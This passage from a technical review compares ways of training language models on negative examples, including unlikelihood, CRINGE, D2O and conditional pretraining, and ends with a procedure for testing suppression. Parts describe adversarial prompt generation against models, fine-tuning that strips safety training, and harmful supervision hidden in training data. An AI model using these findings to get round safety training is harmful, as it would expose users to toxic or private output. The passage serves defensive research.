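The weighted method did better in Tang and colleagues' tests, beating DAPO by an average of 0.8 to 1.2 points across five benchmarks for all three models. When they varied the weights, the best setting gave right answers half the weight of wrong ones, which is much closer to equal weighting than one tenth.

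*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) also separates positive from negative training, in reinforcement learning on the probability of an answer without its question. Positive-only training collapsed, while 20 steps of negative-only training made the model reflect on its work 6.5 times as often as before. This suggests that penalties can draw out habits a model already has, though more reflection doesn't necessarily mean more right answers.

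### Are negative signals better in principle?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that people's preferences depend on context and on many qualities at once, so no finite set of comparisons can capture them. Models trained on preferences therefore learn shortcuts, such as agreeing with the user. In Cheng's account, errors are instead separate, checkable and limited in number. Each prohibition permanently removes some responses, and after enough prohibitions nearly all the remaining responses are acceptable. Cheng compares this with Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, but no number of confirmations can prove it.

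This position paper has no new experiments, and its evidence is weaker than it looks. One central example, Zhu and colleagues' result, didn't carry over to Wu and colleagues' puzzles. Another, the preference method KTO, learns from desirable responses as well as undesirable ones. Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, also trains on the revised answers, which are positive examples. NPO likewise needed a loss on text the model should retain to get its best unlearning results.

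The argument also fails for problems with one right answer. Learning that 217 is the right answer to an AIME question rules out 999 alternatives, while learning that it is wrong rules out only one. A training update can also undo an earlier one because both change the same weights, whereas a new rule never removes an old one. For example, Razin and colleagues trained models mostly to prefer one refusal over another, and the models then refused fewer unsafe requests.

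Cheng predicts that models with more "negative knowledge" will give shorter, denser responses. Tang and colleagues found the opposite during training. Responses got longer when models trained only on wrong answers and shorter when they trained only on right ones.

Cheng limits the claim, saying that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, while safety, factual accuracy and consistency should rely on prohibitions. This narrower claim is more plausible, at least where people can list the errors in advance.

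Unreliable checkers provide a better case for negatives. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers checkers whose "wrong" verdicts are usually correct but whose "right" verdicts often aren't. Suppose 10% of answers are right, and the checker passes all of them along with 20% of the wrong ones. Then 28% of all answers pass, and 64% of those are wrong. Rewarding all the passed answers would mostly reinforce mistakes. The proposed method instead treats them as unlabelled and lowers the likelihood of failed answers with an NPO-style penalty, which is stronger when more answers to the same question have passed. Undetected mistakes can still gain some of the probability taken from the failures, but the method doesn't reward them directly.

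### Why fixed datasets are different

In nearly all these experiments, the model wrote new answers every few updates. If the answers come from a fixed file instead, the same negative-only code performs unbounded gradient ascent, while positive-only training becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. The two methods therefore have different objectives on stored answers, even though they share one on fresh answers.

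Training on stored answers also keeps each answer's weight fixed as the model improves. If the model first solves a question in two of eight attempts, GRPO gives each right answer a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Once the model solves it in seven of eight, fresh answers would get +0.38 if right and −2.65 if wrong, concentrating the correction on the one remaining mistake.

On samples from a slightly older policy, NFT reduces its penalty gradually, whereas GRPO's clipping cuts it off abruptly. But NFT's derivation requires that the older policy wrote the wrong answers and that its success rate on each question is known, so the derivation doesn't cover mistakes written by people or by another model.

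There is less evidence from fixed datasets, and it is mixed. Negatives helped considerably in Le Roux and colleagues' TOPR runs but made little consistent difference in Mu and colleagues' unlikelihood runs.

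## Suppressing unwanted text

When the aim is to stop a behaviour, rare failures matter more. A model can still be useful if it gets one maths problem in ten wrong, but not if it insults one customer in ten or gives out someone's home address. There is also usually no single right reply to put in place of the bad one.

### Five ways to use labelled text in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared ways of using bad text while a model first learns language. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens for three separate goals: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, a style guide. Automatic scorers rated every sentence or line of code. Besides ordinary maximum likelihood on everything, they tried five methods:

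- Filtering discards documents with poor average scores.
- Conditional training puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line, trains on all of it, and supplies the "good" marker when the model writes.
- Unlikelihood training imitates the good segments and applies the bounded penalty to every token of the bad ones.
- Two reward-weighting methods imitate everything, with more weight on text that scores well.

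Conditional training marks each sentence as "good" or "bad" and trains the model to imitate both kinds. Its loss has no term that penalizes bad text, and training makes bad text more likely, though only after the "bad" marker. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, text generated after the "good" marker would follow p+, the distribution of good text, just as if the bad sentences had been removed from the training data. In practice, keeping those sentences helps because the model also learns grammar and facts from them. However, anyone who supplies the "bad" marker can still get the model to write bad text.

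Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and offered one of the best trade-offs on all three tasks. Filtering came close, and did better on code style, but reduced general ability more on two tasks. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot, but reduced personal information and style errors only slightly. Reward weighting had little effect on any of the tasks.

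Korbak and colleagues then had another model write prompts meant to provoke bad output, building on the most successful ones for ten rounds. Against these prompts, unlikelihood was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. The most effective toxicity prompts raised the average score to 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditional model, but only to around 0.01 for the unlikelihood model.

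This robustness came with weaker performance on other tasks. The unlikelihood model trained against toxicity did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, and the one trained on code solved the fewest programming problems. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the models scored as follows.

| Pretraining method | Trained against toxicity | Trained against personal information |
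|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward weighting (two versions) | 58.2, 66.0 | 70.1, 72.7 |

The labels may explain some of the damage. Sentences appear to have been labelled toxic if their predicted probability of toxicity was above just 0.00078, so the penalty probably fell on many harmless ones. For code, the best setting gave the penalty a weight of 0.01, which is close to no penalty at all.

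The weak result on personal information may arise because the penalty pushes a word's logit down with a force equal to the word's probability. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing someone's name next, spread evenly over 1,000 names. Each name has probability 0.0005, so the penalty pushes its logit down with a force of only 0.0005, although the model writes a name half the time. The penalty pushes much harder on an insult that relies on a few common words.

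Korbak and colleagues also compared feedback throughout pretraining with feedback only late in training. On personal information, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when used for the last half of training, and 0.0023 when used for the last tenth. Attackers needed ten rounds to push a model trained with feedback from the start to the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. The late-feedback runs used supervised fine-tuning because the researchers couldn't get competitive results from reinforcement learning, so the comparison provides little evidence about the reinforcement learning that developers now use.

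### Labels and filters since then

Later work on pretraining has used the labels and filters more than the penalty. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning marker through unsafe passages, then steers generation away from continuations likely to produce the marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that, after further fine-tuning on harmless maths, such measures worked best if they had begun at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single tokens gives a better trade-off than removing documents, but warns against relying on filtering alone.

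*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) questions whether safety work during pretraining is worthwhile, citing arguments that safety training afterwards gives better results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing both. Its developers filtered the pretraining data, then trained a separate safety model by supervised and reinforcement learning and distilled it into the final model.

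Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested whether a penalty adds anything to not imitating bad text. They mixed 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter into the last 4 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining. One version applied the unlikelihood penalty to toxic tokens. Another used masking, a form of positive-only training in which the model reads the toxic tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them.

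Both versions recognised toxic comments better and wrote less toxic text than a model that imitated all the Reddit text. Neither version beat the other on both measures. A model that had seen none of the Reddit text wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity.

The penalty did more harm than masking on harmless Reddit text, where perplexity was 17.91 with the penalty and 17.14 with masking, though the two were level on general text. The penalty was also more sensitive to labelling mistakes. Wang and colleagues could mask all 115 million tokens labelled definitely or possibly toxic, but penalising the possibly toxic tokens hurt the model, so they penalised only the 34 million labelled definitely toxic. On this evidence, masking is the safer choice for text that a classifier has labelled.

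### Contradictions in dialogue

A contradiction is harder to filter out than an insult because none of its words are offensive in themselves. "I love running" is a fine reply unless the speaker has just said she hates it. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* took its examples from Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. It used the 110,000 contradictions as negative examples and the other pairs as positive ones.

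The researchers tested each model on an acceptable reply and a contradiction, and counted the reply with lower perplexity as the model's choice.

| Acceptable reply | Chosen before | Chosen after |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the first sentence, same conversation | 72% | 96% |
| Follows from it, matched by meaning only | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 18% | 78% |

The original model did much worse than chance on neutral replies, probably because contradictions repeat so many of the first sentence's words. Unlikelihood training raised the average perplexity of contradictions from 12.5 to 248.9, which makes a typical ten-token contradiction about 10¹³ times less likely. On ordinary dialogue, perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

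The acceptable replies also became less likely, even though training included positive examples of the same kinds. For those matched by meaning only, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6. The model's choices improved because the likelihood of contradictions fell much further, as in likelihood displacement. In a second test with whole conversations, the acceptable replies did become more likely, and the model chose neutral replies over contradictions 70% of the time, up from 37%.

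The original model was trained on Reddit and general dialogue but not on the positive pairs, so the experiment has no positive-only baseline. The experiment also scores supplied sentences rather than text the model generates, and a model can rate "I love running" as very unlikely but still write "jogging is my favourite thing".

### CRINGE: comparing each bad token with an alternative

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, changed the penalty so that it compares each bad token with something the model might have written instead. At each position in a bad reply, the method takes the model's k most likely tokens, leaves out the bad one, and draws one of the rest at random in proportion to their probabilities. With s⁻ for the logit of the bad token and s⁺ for that of the alternative, the loss is

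log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

The contrastive loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient pushes the bad token's logit down and the alternative's up with equal strength, p/(p + a), where p is the bad token's probability and a is the alternative's. The unlikelihood loss pushes the bad token's logit down with strength p, however likely the alternatives are.

| Bad token, p | Alternative, a | Unlikelihood push | CRINGE push |
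|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

The case in the second row is common in conversation, where dozens of words could come next and none has a high probability. Unlikelihood barely lowers the bad token's probability there, while CRINGE pushes the token down strongly until it is well below its rivals. CRINGE also controls which token gains probability, but that token may be no better. For example, it could replace one insult with another. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a model good enough to supply reasonable alternatives.

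A second round of training can catch some bad replacements. The model answers the training prompts again, a classifier labels the new replies good or bad, and training repeats with those replies added. The table gives test results for a 400-million-parameter dialogue model. One classifier judged whether its replies to toxic prompts were safe, and another judged whether its replies avoided contradictions.

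| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Choosing the best of several replies with a classifier | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

In ordinary conversation, unlikelihood and CRINGE had about the same word overlap with human replies. The 99.9% safety score probably overstates how safe the repeated version is, because the classifier that produced the score had also labelled its training replies. A separate toxicity scorer confirmed that CRINGE was strong compared with the other methods. In a third task, where people had marked a chatbot's replies as good or bad, the advantage over unlikelihood was small, and on topics absent from training the repeated version did slightly worse (17.8 against 18.5 for word overlap). The tables don't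 include a model fine-tuned on the good replies alone, so the results compare ways of using negative examples without showing how much those examples add.

### Human labels for bad replies only

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Negating Negatives* that people are better at spotting harmful replies than at supplying good ones. In the safety datasets they examined, the preferred reply was often only slightly less harmful than the rejected one, and sometimes toxic itself. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), therefore keeps the human-labelled bad replies and discards the preferred ones.

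D2O's loss is the same as DPO's, except that it replaces the preferred reply's log-ratio to the reference with the average log-ratio of several replies, usually eleven, that the model wrote itself. If one of the eleven is harmful, it gets one eleventh of the upward push, whereas a harmful preferred reply in DPO gets all of it.

Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, was trained on about 14,000 prompts, each with one bad reply. Reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better).

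| Method | Replies made more likely | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.6 |
| Positive-only | human-preferred | −0.35 | −12.18 | 33.2 |
| Positive-only | the model's own | −1.44 | −13.53 | 27.0 |
| Gradient ascent on negatives | none | 1.21 | −12.01 | 38.6 |
| NPO-style loss | none | −0.91 | −13.49 | – |
| DPO | human-preferred | −1.02 | −13.39 | 38.6 |
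| DPO | the model's own | −2.97 | −11.88 | 38.6 |
| D2O | the model's own, averaged | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.7 |

With the model's own replies as positives, adding human-labelled bad replies lowered the harmfulness score from −1.44 to −2.97 under DPO and −4.27 under D2O. This is fairly good evidence that negatives help, though some of the difference may come from the reference model, which both losses use and positive-only training lacks. The positive-only runs also lost a lot of general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, which suggests that they needed an anchor or gentler settings.

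Duan and colleagues call the result in the gradient-ascent row catastrophic unlearning, but the MMLU score didn't change and harmfulness barely did, so the run may have ended before it had much effect.

D2O also lowered the model's helpfulness score from the reward model, but DPO on the model's own replies did not. GPT-4 still preferred D2O's replies to the original model's in 62% of comparisons, while it preferred the replies from that version of DPO in 52%. Two people rated replies to 200 prompts and found D2O's the least harmful, and about as helpful as those from DPO trained on the full human dataset of 330,000 examples.

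The description "without human positive samples" could mislead, because the prompts included moral instructions when the model wrote its own replies. Without those instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09, about 5% of the full improvement. The bad replies helped a great deal, but only alongside good ones, which the instructions made easy to get.

### Recent work on safety examples

Other researchers have since tried to improve both the good and the bad examples. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) pairs very safe replies with deliberately toxic ones rather than near-misses. This makes some sense for safety, since Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar refusals made models refuse less. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) replaces the stock refusals used as good examples with a model's explanations of how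 and why a request is harmful.

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) trains a separate copy of the model to imitate unsafe replies, then compares it with a safe copy to find harmful tokens hidden in other training data. As with Hamdan and Yuret's negative model, the training can't diverge, and nobody will deploy the unsafe copy. The method needs few unsafe samples. Attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time with 2,500 samples and 15.1% with 500, but 19.8% with 250.

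### Whether the behaviour is gone

Even a small chance of a harmful reply can be too high. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, someone who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of getting the reply. A different prompt can also make it much more likely. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, attackers were still finding more effective prompts at the end of the tenth round, against every training method tested.

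Training a model to suppress a reply usually doesn't remove the knowledge behind it. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), even limited fine-tuning on harmful examples can substantially weaken a model's safety training, and recognising harm appears to be partly separate from refusing. In most such cases, the model had learned the harmful content in pretraining, and later training only made the model less likely to produce it.

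Negative examples might also teach a model something it didn't know. To make one particular text much less likely, the model has to store enough about that text to recognise it. In 2023, Fabien Roger tested whether a model could later use such knowledge to produce the text.

He used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and made-up passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26. The model could know a password only by meeting it in training, which had three phases:

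1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to a fixed set of 2,560 negative ones, again after "regular". Each negative password appeared 60 times, so the model could memorise it.
3. The model learned to write 95% of the negative passwords after the word "reverse", while the earlier training continued. The other 5% never appeared as text to produce.

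If the model had learned nothing usable about those remaining passwords, it would give each of their tokens a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%, after "reverse". At the best point in the third phase, the probability was about 4.3%, a relative increase of 13%. The effect held over eight runs with different random seeds and was statistically significant. Random passwords, measured the same way, showed no such increase.

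The effect is small. A 13% gain per token makes a whole 16-token password about seven times more likely, but its probability is still around 10⁻²², so the model would practically never write one out. The effect also depended on the third phase explicitly teaching the model to reverse its training on most of the negatives. Roger also had to freeze half of the network's layers so that the model stored the passwords where later layers could use them. The effect appeared only in some models and only when fewer than a quarter of the negatives were held out, and it faded as training went on.

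The result shows that leakage is possible, though not necessarily common, which is a good reason to remove passwords, private addresses and working exploits from negative examples before training. The model can usually learn what to avoid without the exact string. Someone who can see a model's token probabilities might be able to recover the text without the model writing it, because unusually low values could reveal what it had memorised.

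### A test procedure

The test needs three models: the original, one trained on the positives alone, and one trained on both the positives and negatives. Some negatives should be set aside for the test before training starts.

It is better to test on whole kinds of bad reply that were left out of training, because a random split puts near-copies of the same reply in both the training and test sets. In the shop example, this would mean training on invented refund policies and testing on invented warranty policies. If the model stops inventing refund policies but still invents warranty policies, it has learned to avoid only the kind it was trained on.

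Each held-out bad reply needs several paraphrases, and each prompt needs a few different phrasings. Suppose the log-probability per token of "you have ninety days to return it" falls from −0.5 to −3.0, while that of "bring it back within three months" only falls from −0.9 to −1.0. Training has then suppressed one wording of the false returns policy, but the model can still state it in other words.

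**Sampled replies.** Scores on supplied sentences don't show what the model now says instead, so each model should answer the same prompts several times, with the sampling settings that real users will get. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) offers a useful starting point for sorting the replies. It separates refusals from helpful answers, for both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests. The scheme also needs groups for harmful answers and for replies that are garbled or irrelevant. For example, one of CRINGE's replies to an obscene message offered sympathy and then asked about pets, which was safe but barely relevant.

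The classifier that sorts the replies shouldn't be the one that labelled the training data, and a person should read a sample from every group. Even if none of 300 replies is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 replies, all of them harmless.

**Tests of suppression should try to bring the behaviour back.** A few rounds of adversarial prompts, each round building on the prompts that worked before, will show whether failures level off or keep increasing. Brief fine-tuning on harmless data, such as school maths, shows whether the suppression survives ordinary later use. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, the test should also include fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset.

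**Tests for damage should include harmless text that resembles the negatives.** A general benchmark can miss the damage. With Wang and colleagues' penalty, the damage showed up on harmless Reddit text but not on general text. For the shop, the equivalent test would use true statements about refunds, in the same style as the false ones. A model trained against toxic or false text should also still recognise such text when asked, since people may want to use the model for moderation or checking.
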